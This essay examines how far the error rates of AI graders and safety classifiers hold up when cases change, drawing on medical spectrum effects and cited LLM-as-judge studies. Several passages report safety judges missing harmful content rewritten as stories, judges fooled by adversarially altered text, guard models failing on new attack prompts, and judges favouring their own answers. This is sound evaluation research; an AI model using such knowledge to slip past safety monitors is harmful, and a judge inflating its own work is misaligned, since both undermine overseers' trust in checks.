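Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model gives a listener a way to work out a source's reliability from nothing. One difficulty is handling a series of reports. The simulated listeners updated their beliefs after each report and used the results as the starting point for the next. This is convenient but loses information, because after one report the listener's beliefs about the claim and about the source are no longer independent.

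Suppose that $h$, $r$ and $a$ are all 0.5 and that a source says "yes" and then "no" about the same claim. In Bovens and Hartmann's model a reliable source can't contradict itself, so trust should fall to 0, but updating one step at a time leaves it at 0.33. The order of the reports also affects the result, though it is hard to see why a rational listener should care about it. Two "yes" reports followed by a "no" leave trust at 0.23, while "yes", "no", "yes" leaves it at 0.33.

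Considering all the reports together removes these errors. Merdes and colleagues object that the listener then isn't really learning about the source, because the listener never uses the revised trust to weigh the next report. This seems too strong, since a listener who has heard a "yes" and a "no" will rightly give a third report no weight, even in a joint calculation. Their more serious objection is that the listener's initial trust in the source keeps affecting belief in the claim no matter how many reports arrive.

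Olsson's model makes this easy to see. Start with no opinion about the claim and the distribution $\tau(x) = 2x$, and suppose that $k$ of $n$ reports say "yes". The joint calculation gives

$$\text{belief in the claim} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

If a source answers "yes" in 800 of 1,000 reports, the listener's belief in the claim is 0.80, and another million reports in the same proportion would not change it. The reports fit two explanations equally well. Either the claim is true and the source is right 80% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 20% of the time. The listener favors the first explanation by four to one only because the initial distribution gave it four times as much weight. Someone who knew that the source was right 80% of the time would be practically certain of the claim.

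We can settle this with true labels, but not with more verdicts. Merdes and colleagues note that order effects are rarely a concern with medical tests, because doctors judge a test's reliability by the extensive testing it had to pass before reaching the market, not by their own use of it. Labels have a weakness too, since outcome-based methods treat the outcomes as certain. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that someone could ask what justifies that certainty. For practical purposes, they still accept the distinction between a test of unknown reliability and an outcome that people can later establish by ordinary standards.

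### How people revise their trust

People seem to judge sources by whether their claims match expectations. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to rate claims and sources on scales from 0 to 10. In one scenario, a man called Michael, who was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough.

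In the first pair of experiments, 99 people rated how convincing the claims were and 131 rated how reliable the sources were. Reliable sources made claims more convincing by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones made them less convincing by 0.72. Expected claims raised a source's reliability rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12.

Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments with 79 people each, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The source's effects on the claim were larger this time, at +2.23 and −1.73. Expected claims again raised the source's rating, by 0.51. Unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.64 to +0.22, so this experiment does not settle whether surprising claims reduce trust.

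In a further experiment that never mentioned reliability, 416 people read an expected or an unexpected claim and then rated a second, neutral claim from the same source. Their ratings were 0.64 points higher if the first claim had been expected. This is good evidence that people carry trust over from one claim to the next without being asked to.

Collins and colleagues found that ratings fell after an unreliable source's report. They take this as support for Olsson's model, since a report from a random source should leave belief unchanged. The support is weaker than it looks because they asked how convincing a claim was, and a person may find "valium cures coughs" less convincing from a drug addict without coming to believe the opposite. A drug addict also has an obvious motive to recommend valium, and neither model represents that motive.

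Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, measured how trust changed over several reports. They told 100 participants, one report at a time, that three economists were certain the UK stock market would crash within six months. Before the reports, participants put the chance of a crash at 0.29 and the economists' reliability at 0.64. Trust in the first economist fell after the first report, then recovered as the others agreed. By the end, trust was 0.62 and belief in the crash was 0.65.

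Bovens and Hartmann's model gives the same pattern. With $h = 0.2$ and $r$ and $a$ at 0.5, trust in the first of several independent sources falls from 0.50 to 0.29 after its own report, then rises to 0.46 when a second source agrees and to 0.58 when a third does. The recovery depends on the sources being independent, and graders built from similar models may not be. In a second scenario, biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow. Participants already thought this likely (0.77), and their trust in the biologists barely changed. That fits the model only if participants thought an unreliable biologist would say "yes" about 70% of the time. Madsen and colleagues did not measure this, so the salmon result is a weak test of the model.

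### Reliability as a fixed trait

In both models, the source stays the same while the listener's trust in it changes. Bovens and Hartmann's source is permanently either truthful or random, and Olsson's has the same value of $x$ for every claim it reports on. Noor and Yang likewise hold trust in a source fixed across the error profiles it might announce, which they note is plausible only for a range of announcements over which its credibility doesn't vary.

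A listener who assumes that a source's reliability is constant will be slow to notice when it changes, even with access to true labels. Suppose a grader is right on 900 of its first 1,000 cases and then, after an update, on only 60 of the next 100. Its overall accuracy is still 87%, and the long record makes the listener more confident in that figure. A model that let reliability change would give recent verdicts more weight.

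A listener who judges a source by how well its reports match expectations may also think the source has changed when only the cases have. If a new language model gives correct answers of an unfamiliar kind, a grader that marks them correctly will pass many answers that its user doubts. The user will then trust the grader less, although its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

Reliability can also depend on what the report is about. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, imagine a politician who keeps defending their own party's disastrous policies. A listener who tracks only reliability will conclude that the politician is usually wrong. If an interviewer then asks about one of the party's successful policies, this listener should expect the politician to be wrong again and call it a failure, but anyone who has watched politics would expect the politician to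 praise it.

Young and de‐Wit therefore replace the single trait with expertise, bias strength and bias direction. An unbiased expert reports the truth, and an unbiased non-expert answers at random. A fully biased source endorses whatever favours its side, so it is right only when the truth also favours that side.

Graders can have biases of this kind. A judge that always preferred the longer of two answers would be right 80% of the time on a check set where the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, but its accuracy would fall to 30% on new cases where the longer answer is better in only 30% of pairs. A user who knew only its overall accuracy on the check set would have no warning of this drop.

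## Whether error rates belong to the grader or to its cases

The judge that always prefers the longer answer can become less accurate when the pairs change, even though it follows the same rule. Accuracy usually depends on the base rate, so it shouldn't be expected to stay fixed. Sensitivity and specificity look more like properties of the grader, because each is calculated from one column of the two-by-two table, regardless of how many cases are in the other. But they may also change, depending on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

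### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for a case, such as a question together with an answer to it, $z$ for its true label and $\hat z$ for the grader's verdict. A population of cases is a joint probability distribution over $x$ and $z$, which can be split in two ways:

$$P(x, z) = P(x)\,P(z \mid x) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z).$$

$P(z \mid x)$ is the probability that a particular case is positive, and $P(x \mid z)$ describes what the positive or negative cases are like.

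In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(z \mid x)$ does not. For example, a marker that passed its check on school algebra starts grading university algebra. The questions are different, but the standard for a correct answer is the same.

In label shift, $P(z)$ changes but $P(x \mid z)$ does not. Suppose a weaker model replaces the one that wrote the answers. The shift is a pure label shift if the new model makes the same kinds of mistakes, only more often, and its correct answers look like the old model's.

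In concept shift, $P(z \mid x)$ changes, so the same case can get a different true label. This happens to a safety classifier when a company bans a kind of medical advice that it used to allow.

| | What changes | What stays the same | Measures that are sure to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(z \mid x)$ | Error rate on any single case, but no average over cases |
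| Label shift | $P(z)$ | $P(x \mid z)$ | Sensitivity, specificity, Youden's J |
| Concept shift (with the same cases) | $P(z \mid x)$ | $P(x)$ | Pass rate, test-retest consistency |

Label shift leaves the error profile alone because a grader responds only to $x$. Its sensitivity is an average over the positive cases,

$$P(\hat z = 1 \mid z = 1) = \sum_x P(\hat z = 1 \mid x)\,P(x \mid z = 1),$$

and neither factor on the right has changed. The answer-marker, with its sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, illustrates how much can change anyway. Suppose the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so that only 100 of the next 1,000 answers are correct. The marker passes 90 of these, along with 270 of the 900 wrong answers.

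| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Share of passes that are right | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Share of fails that are right | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.28 |

If the marker reported 75% confidence in every pass, that confidence was calibrated before the change and is three times too high after it.

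Accuracy changes much less with the base rate than the predictive value of a pass does. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $b$, accuracy equals $c + (s - c)\,b$, so a change in the base rate affects it only in proportion to the gap between $s$ and $c$. As *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* points out, accuracy does not depend on the base rate if sensitivity and specificity are equal. If label shift lowered the base rate from 0.5 to 0.1, a grader with both at 0.8 would stay 80% accurate, but the share of its passes that were right would fall from 80% to 31%.

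Concept shift has the opposite effect. The verdicts stay the same, but their correctness changes. Suppose someone revises the answer key for the original 1,000 answers, and 100 answers that the marker passed now count as wrong. The marker still passes the same 600 answers, so nobody could detect the change from the verdicts alone. But its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.58, its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.875 and its accuracy from 80% to 70%.

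Lee and colleagues treat the true label as a function of the case, which makes $P(z \mid x)$ always 0 or 1. Label shift is then a special kind of covariate shift, in which the balance between correct and incorrect answers changes but the mix of cases within each group does not. A grader's owner has to judge whether a real change in the cases is likely to leave the mix within each group unchanged.

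### The argument for a fixed error profile

Sensitivity and specificity will be the same on the new cases as on the check set if two conditions hold. The first is that the grader and its prompt have not changed. The second is that either a case affects the verdict only through its true label, or the mix of cases within each label is stable.

Lee and colleagues assume a fixed profile because the same judge and prompt mark both sets. That supports the premise about the grader, but it isn't evidence about the cases.

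Medicine has a similar tradition. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", and leaves the exceptions aside as an advanced topic. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the idea to Ledley and Lusted, who thought the two rates depended on how a disease works in the body, not on the population. The paper objects that the usual definition of sensitivity is incomplete because it doesn't specify which population the people with the disease belong to.

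The same objection applies to graders. Suppose wrong answers come in several kinds, that kind $k$ makes up a share $v_k$ of all wrong answers, and that the marker correctly fails a share $c_k$ of that kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} = \sum_k v_k\,c_k.$$

Specificity is an average of the grader's accuracy on each kind of wrong answer, $c_k$, weighted by that kind's share of the wrong answers, $v_k$, so it depends on the cases as well as the grader. If the $c_k$ stay fixed, specificity stays the same when they are all equal or when the shares don't change. Otherwise it changes, unless the effects of the changing shares happen to cancel. Sensitivity is the same sort of average over correct answers. The second premise can therefore fail even if nobody has changed the grader.

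### The spectrum effect in medical testing

Medical researchers have known about such failures since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a clinical study could misrepresent a test's performance in practice if it included too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. The variation in a test's performance between groups of patients became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because the variation is real and need not come from a badly designed study.

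Their explanation starts from the fact that many diseases are a matter of degree. For example, they define diabetes as a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. Measurements contain some error, so a test can easily miss someone whose true level is 7.1 but will rarely miss someone at 12. The test's sensitivity therefore depends on what share of people with diabetes are close to the threshold.

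Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, many people were near the threshold, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the sick and the healthy were further apart, and sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. The base rate cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both.

They also describe a doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. One report on the test compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. About 10% of the doctor's patients with symptoms of a bacterial infection have one, so Bayes' theorem gives a 78% chance that a patient who tests positive is infected. A second report tested the general population, where the prevalence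 was also 10%, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With those figures, the chance is only 50%. The first calculation used the right base rate but was wrong because its error rates came from patients who were unusually easy to classify.

Tests for Covid-19 behaved much like this invented example. *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing* reports figures from a Cochrane review of 64 studies. Rapid antigen tests detected 94.5% of infections in samples with a lot of virus and 40.7% in samples with less. *Community-based SARS-CoV-2 testing in low-income neighbourhoods in Rotterdam* evaluated one rapid test at pop-up sites. The test's sensitivity was 88.3% among people with symptoms and 71.8% among people without, and specificity was about 99% in both groups. The study's overall sensitivity of 84.1% is an average over 223 infected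 people with symptoms and 78 without. A campaign that tested only people without symptoms should have expected a sensitivity of about 72%.

These figures also depend on what counts as a true positive. The studies compared the rapid tests with PCR, a laboratory test that can find traces of the virus weeks after an infection. Some of the low-virus cases that the rapid tests missed may no longer have been contagious, and those misses would not count as errors if the purpose was to find contagious people.

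Other evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in prevalence, the proportion of people who have the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which had a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. A likely explanation is that where prevalence is higher, the sick people are sicker and more of the healthy people are borderline. Prevalence can't be the direct cause, since adding more sick people of the same kinds would leave both rates unchanged.

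But errors in the reference labels can produce a similar pattern. Suppose the answer-marker's real sensitivity is 0.9 and its real specificity is 0.7 at every base rate, and that 5% of the labels in the check set are wrong at random. At a base rate of 0.5, its measured sensitivity would be 0.87. At a base rate of 0.1, it would be only 0.71, because about a third of the answers labelled "correct" would actually be wrong. Measured specificity would rise slightly, from 0.67 to 0.70. An association with the base rate therefore doesn't establish a spectrum effect by itself. Studies provide better evidence when they record how severe each case is.

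Usher-Smith and colleagues argue that error rates are independent of the population only under conditions that are "rarely met". One of these is that people with and without the disease are equally likely to be misclassified. This seems stricter than necessary, because error rates stay fixed as long as the chance of an error does not vary among cases with the same label. For example, a grader that wrongly failed 10% of every kind of correct answer and wrongly passed 30% of every kind of wrong answer would keep those two rates in any population, even though they differ.

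### Plain and persuasive mistakes

An answer to an arithmetic problem is right or wrong, with no threshold to be near. But a grader can still accept a wrong answer that looks right, just as a medical test can come back positive because of a condition that resembles the one being tested for. For example, kidney failure can raise the level of B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone that can help to diagnose heart failure. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a paper about a stomach infection, there is much evidence that specificity varies with patients' other illnesses.

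Suppose the marker correctly fails 90% of plainly wrong answers but only 40% of persuasive ones. Its check set contained 60% plain mistakes and 40% persuasive ones, which gives a specificity of

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70.$$

A new model then makes fewer plain mistakes, and 80% of its wrong answers are persuasive. The specificity becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.50.$$

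The marker treats each kind of answer exactly as it did before, but if its sensitivity is still 0.9, its J has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

The owner could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model. If half of the new model's answers are correct, the same as before, the marker's pass rate still rises from 60% to 70%. An owner who corrected for the marker's errors using the old profile would calculate that (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 67% of the answers were correct, an apparent gain of 17 percentage points. The owner can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the model improved or the marker's error rates changed, since either would produce a pass rate of 70%.

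Check sets may well contain too many plain mistakes. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Someone who builds a check set by inserting obvious errors into correct answers does something similar. In the example, a check set made only of plain mistakes would give a specificity of 0.9.

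A real judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) kept the judge and prompt the same and changed only the model being graded. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. On biology questions, the judge's sensitivity was 0.975 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.746 for Gemma 3 12B. The base rates were similar, at 72% correct answers for Qwen and 77% for Gemma 3.

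A second judge, Mistral Large, had a sensitivity of 0.988 for Qwen and, again, 0.746 for Gemma 3. Since two judges from different developers both had lower sensitivity for Gemma 3, the cause probably lies in its answers. For instance, Gemma 3's reasoning may have been too thin to support the correct choice once Fiedler removed the final answer. On maths questions, each judge's sensitivity differed by no more than six percentage points between the two models.

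### Measuring narrower classes of cases

Someone who believes in fixed error profiles can reasonably reply that the marker's specificity was always 0.9 on plain mistakes and 0.4 on persuasive ones, and only the average changed. On this view, the error profile is stable within narrow enough classes of cases, so the owner should measure it separately in each class, find out how many of the new cases belong to each, and recalculate the average.

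Several methods rely on this idea. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing answers into groups such as short and long, correcting for the judge's errors within each group, and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that lets a judge's error rates differ between regions of the output space.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which is about testing a new version of a product against the current one, assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every task within a version but allows them to differ between versions. The paper's example judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose that its specificity is only 0.85 on the new version's answers, and that both versions are right half the time. The new version's pass rate will be 52.5% and the old one's 47.5%, a difference due entirely to the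 judge's errors. The paper suggests labelling a sample of answers from both versions to estimate or bound this error.

The reply seems correct in principle, but it becomes trivial if the classes are too narrow, which is the generality problem again. To be useful, a class has to be broad enough for its error rates to be measured, and people must be able to recognise its members without knowing their true labels. "Persuasive mistakes" fails the second test, because an owner who could pick them out wouldn't need a marker. The owner has to use visible features instead, such as length, topic, tone or the model that wrote the answer. A class of confident-sounding answers will contain correct answers as well as mistakes, so it needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

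The owner has to estimate each of these rates from labeled answers. Estimating a specificity of about 0.7 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 320 labeled wrong answers. Estimating a sensitivity of about 0.9 with the same precision requires about 140 labeled correct ones, for a total of roughly 460 labels per class. Three yes-or-no features, such as long or short, confident or hesitant, and technical or not, create eight classes, which together require about 3,700 labels. If only 10% of the answers are correct, the owner will have to label about 1,400 randomly chosen answers per class to find 140 correct ones.

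Fiedler notes that comparing two models with a separate check set for each requires twice as many labels as sharing one. Even then, the estimates can be imprecise. When a third of the biology questions (239) served as the check set, the first judge's specificity on Gemma 3's answers had a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.58.

An owner who only wants an average over the old mix needs fewer labels. Suppose the owner has 323 labelled mistakes, 60% plain and 40% persuasive as in the original mix, and can tell the two kinds apart. The estimate of overall specificity is then accurate to about four points. For a mix of 20% plain and 80% persuasive, the same labels give an estimate accurate only to about seven points, because most of the weight falls on the 129 persuasive mistakes. To be prepared for any mix, the owner needs enough labels in every class, including classes that are currently rare.

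It is also hard to know which classes to use. In medicine, the features that matter are not always the obvious ones. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but by only 3.8 in patients above that range. For someone with a 20% chance of disease beforehand, a positive test would raise the chance to 81% in the first group and 49% in the second.

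Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, looked for such features in data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear. All the women also had a colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix, followed by a biopsy if it found anything abnormal. Using statistical models, Elie and Coste found that the smear's sensitivity or specificity varied with age, study site and the result of a human papillomavirus test.

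They distinguish these effects from changes in the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. For a positive result, this is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on long answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 on short ones, the ratio for a pass is 3 in both classes, so a pass is equally strong evidence in each. An owner who acts only on passes could therefore merge the two classes, but one who acts on fails would need to keep them separate, because a fail is much stronger evidence on long answers.

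Elie and Coste could find the relevant features only because they already had reference results for their patients. A grader's owner would also need a large labelled set to decide how to divide the cases, and a search through many features will find some that seem to matter only by chance. The owner could also miss a difference that matters. On maths questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma 3. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.25 in Qwen's favour to 0.02 in Gemma's, so an owner might have concluded that the two models could share one error profile. Fiedler calculates that using Qwen's profile for both would bias the estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy by about five percentage points, although the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

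Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a test on the population in which people will use it, which would avoid the need to choose classes. A grader's owner often can't do this in advance, because the next model has not yet written its answers. If those answers include a kind of mistake that the check set did not contain, the owner would have no labels for that class, however carefully they divided the old cases.

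## How far error rates move on new cases

New kinds of mistake are especially likely when a stronger model starts writing the answers. Researchers have measured how graders perform after that change, and after changes in style, length and policy. Some graders were barely affected, while others lost most of their sensitivity or specificity.

### Judges of stronger models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then marked answers from all 15 without seeing the answer key. Most judges usually accepted more than 70% of correct answers, whichever model wrote them. But nearly all judges missed a larger share of wrong answers when the answering model was stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from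 Qwen3-32B.

Suppose half of each model's answers are correct and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. The judge's Youden's J is then 0.63 for Llama and 0.12 for Qwen3. Of the answers it passes, 75% are correct for Llama and 53% for Qwen3. It passes 64% of Llama's answers and 89% of Qwen3's, so Qwen3 would look far better even though the two models are equally accurate.

The kind of mistake explains the drop better than question difficulty does. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Harder questions are unlikely to be the cause, because Zhou and colleagues calculated specificity only on questions that every model had got wrong at least once. The earlier example involved the same shift from plain to persuasive mistakes, but its invented numbers gave a smaller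 effect.

Difficult questions did lower sensitivity. The judges tended to solve each problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they were grading, so they rejected correct answers when their own solutions were wrong. On hard problems, 39% of wrong rejections involved such a mistake. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) likewise found that judges graded other models' answers more accurately on questions they could answer themselves.

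*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same weakness in Qwen2.5-72B, which caught weak models' mistakes but passed too many wrong answers from strong models. The errors of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B depended less on which model wrote the answers, but only because it passed too many wrong answers from weak and strong models alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied a crude kind of judge, which passes an answer only if it matches the judge's own answer to the same multiple-choice question. These judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones. The overrating occurs because a judge passes wrong answers that match its own. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

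Suppose the judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, and the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A stronger model is right on 95, including 79 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on four questions, and if they give the same wrong answer to two or three of those, the stronger model scores about 81. A weaker model is right on 50 questions, including 45 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on 15, and if they give the same wrong answer to nine of those, the weaker model scores 54. The measured gap between the two models is then about 27 points, while the true gap is 45.

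Whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on how it works. A judge that reads the reasoning may accept a persuasive mistake, while one that relies on its own answer can't give credit for a correct answer that differs from it.

AI judges can have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of work as well as unfamiliar authors. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on the work of AI research agents, the best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, detected 54.5% of the faults in the agents' tool use and 47.5% of those in their reports. These figures show a weakness, but without a baseline on older tasks they don't show how far accuracy fell. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports accuracy separately for eight conditions, including the length and order of the answers, and finds that judges with high overall accuracy can still do badly under particular conditions. New cases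 could easily include more of the conditions a judge handles badly.

### Judges of their own answers

A judge's error rates may also change when the new answers come from the judge itself or a related model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. For criteria that an answer had failed, they measured how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. They divided the first rate by the second, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

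On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. On simple writing instructions, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks. Its verdicts on the coding problems were 97% right overall, and even if it passed all of its own failures, a ratio of 20 means it passed only about 5% of the unrelated models' failures. The ratio may also partly reflect difficulty, since GPT-5 may be unable to recognise anyone's mistakes on problems it got wrong itself. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 does not include that control.

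In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by taking comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse of the two and replacing that answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, its mistake has nothing to do with authorship. They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the control accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers to reading questions an average vote of 33.5%, and gave the substitutes 7.6 percentage points more.

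On open-ended requests, 23 of Gemma 2 9B's 44 points of self-preference remained. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the remainder was about zero for the three smallest and rose to 12 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. The true labels for these requests came from a vote of three other models, a method that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) introduced to separate self-preference from real quality. Part of the remainder may therefore be disagreement with those three models about which answers were better.

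Being told who wrote an answer can bias a judge even if it has no preference for its own style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score their own and other models' selections on a task with no right answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Removing such labels is an easy precaution.

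Self-preference can bias scores enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that it moved scores by up to 10 points, and that GPT-5 overrated itself by about four. They measured both against a majority vote of five models, because the benchmark's criteria have no answer key. Anyone who plans to grade models from the judge's own family should include some of those models' answers in the check set.

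### Style and policy

Safety judges have to recognise the same harmful content in many forms. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses and had a language model rewrite them as lists, news reports and stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the true labels had not changed. The lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, and the news style had mixed effects. The stories had the largest effect:

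| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 0.40 → 0.26 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 0.84 → 0.80 |

With 50 responses of each kind, the HarmBench classifier's increase of 24 percentage points amounts to 12 responses, and WildGuard's increase of 10 points amounts to five. The judges that missed more harm also raised fewer false alarms. WildGuard's J hardly changed, so the story style mostly acted like a higher cut-off. The HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma also became worse at telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

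Text that someone has altered to fool the judge is a harder test than ordinary changes of style. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, but two simple alterations made it miss every harmful response.

When a policy changes, so do the true labels (concept shift). The owner of a language-model judge can put the new policy in the prompt, but the judge may not follow it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly did not change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they had learned. After editing the prompt, the owner therefore still needs cases labelled under the new policy to check whether the judge follows it.

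### Responses that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automatically searching for a prompt that works. People labelled 6,642 of the responses for harm, and the researchers compared these labels with four safety judges' verdicts. To compare accuracy across methods and models, they used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful.

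When the two classes are the same size, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so a classifier with 50% accuracy has a J of 0 and does no better than chance. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which gives J values of −0.10 and 0.16.

Accuracy also depended on the attack method. For a judge called JailJudge, the researchers calculated AUROC, the probability that a random harmful response gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across methods, close enough to the chance level of 0.5 that no cut-off would make the judge accurate.

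Accuracy also varied with the type of request. The average over all requests was 57% according to the text (53% according to a figure caption), but it was 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. The researchers chose those 41 based on the judges' accuracy, so 70% is probably somewhat too high for new responses to the same requests.

People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so these numbers do not describe ordinary traffic. The filter removed most plain refusals, which nearly any judge would get right. Of the flagged responses, 5,205 were harmless and 1,437 harmful, so only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were right. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) The 2,746 responses are a balanced sample of those flagged, and the harmless ones are all cases that StrongREJECT got wrong.

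Suppose the models give 10,000 responses, of which 9,500 are plain refusals and StrongREJECT flags the other 500. A second judge that marks every refusal as harmless but is right on only 55% of the flagged responses would be right on 97.8% of the total. Its specificity would be far lower on the flagged set than on all responses. Sensitivity is probably higher on the flagged set, because the filter also removed harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, and other judges might well have missed those too.

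The selected set is still the right one for some purposes. Researchers who test a model's defences often count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its outputs. A method that makes thousands of attempts can therefore look successful through false alarms alone. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

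### Guard models on unseen prompts

Guard models are safety classifiers that developers put in front of a language model to block harmful requests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

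Part of this kind of drop comes from the base rate, since harmful prompts made up 62% of the public set and 93% of the new set. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21.8% of harmful prompts overall and cleared 97.3% of harmless ones. If these rates were the same in both sets, its accuracy on the new prompts would be 0.93 × 21.8% + 0.07 × 97.3% = 27%. The same calculation for other guards gives the middle column below:

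| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Expected on new prompts if only the mix changed | Measured on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 83% | 34% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87% | 79% | 42% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 85% | 78% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51% | 27% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56% | 51% | 50% |

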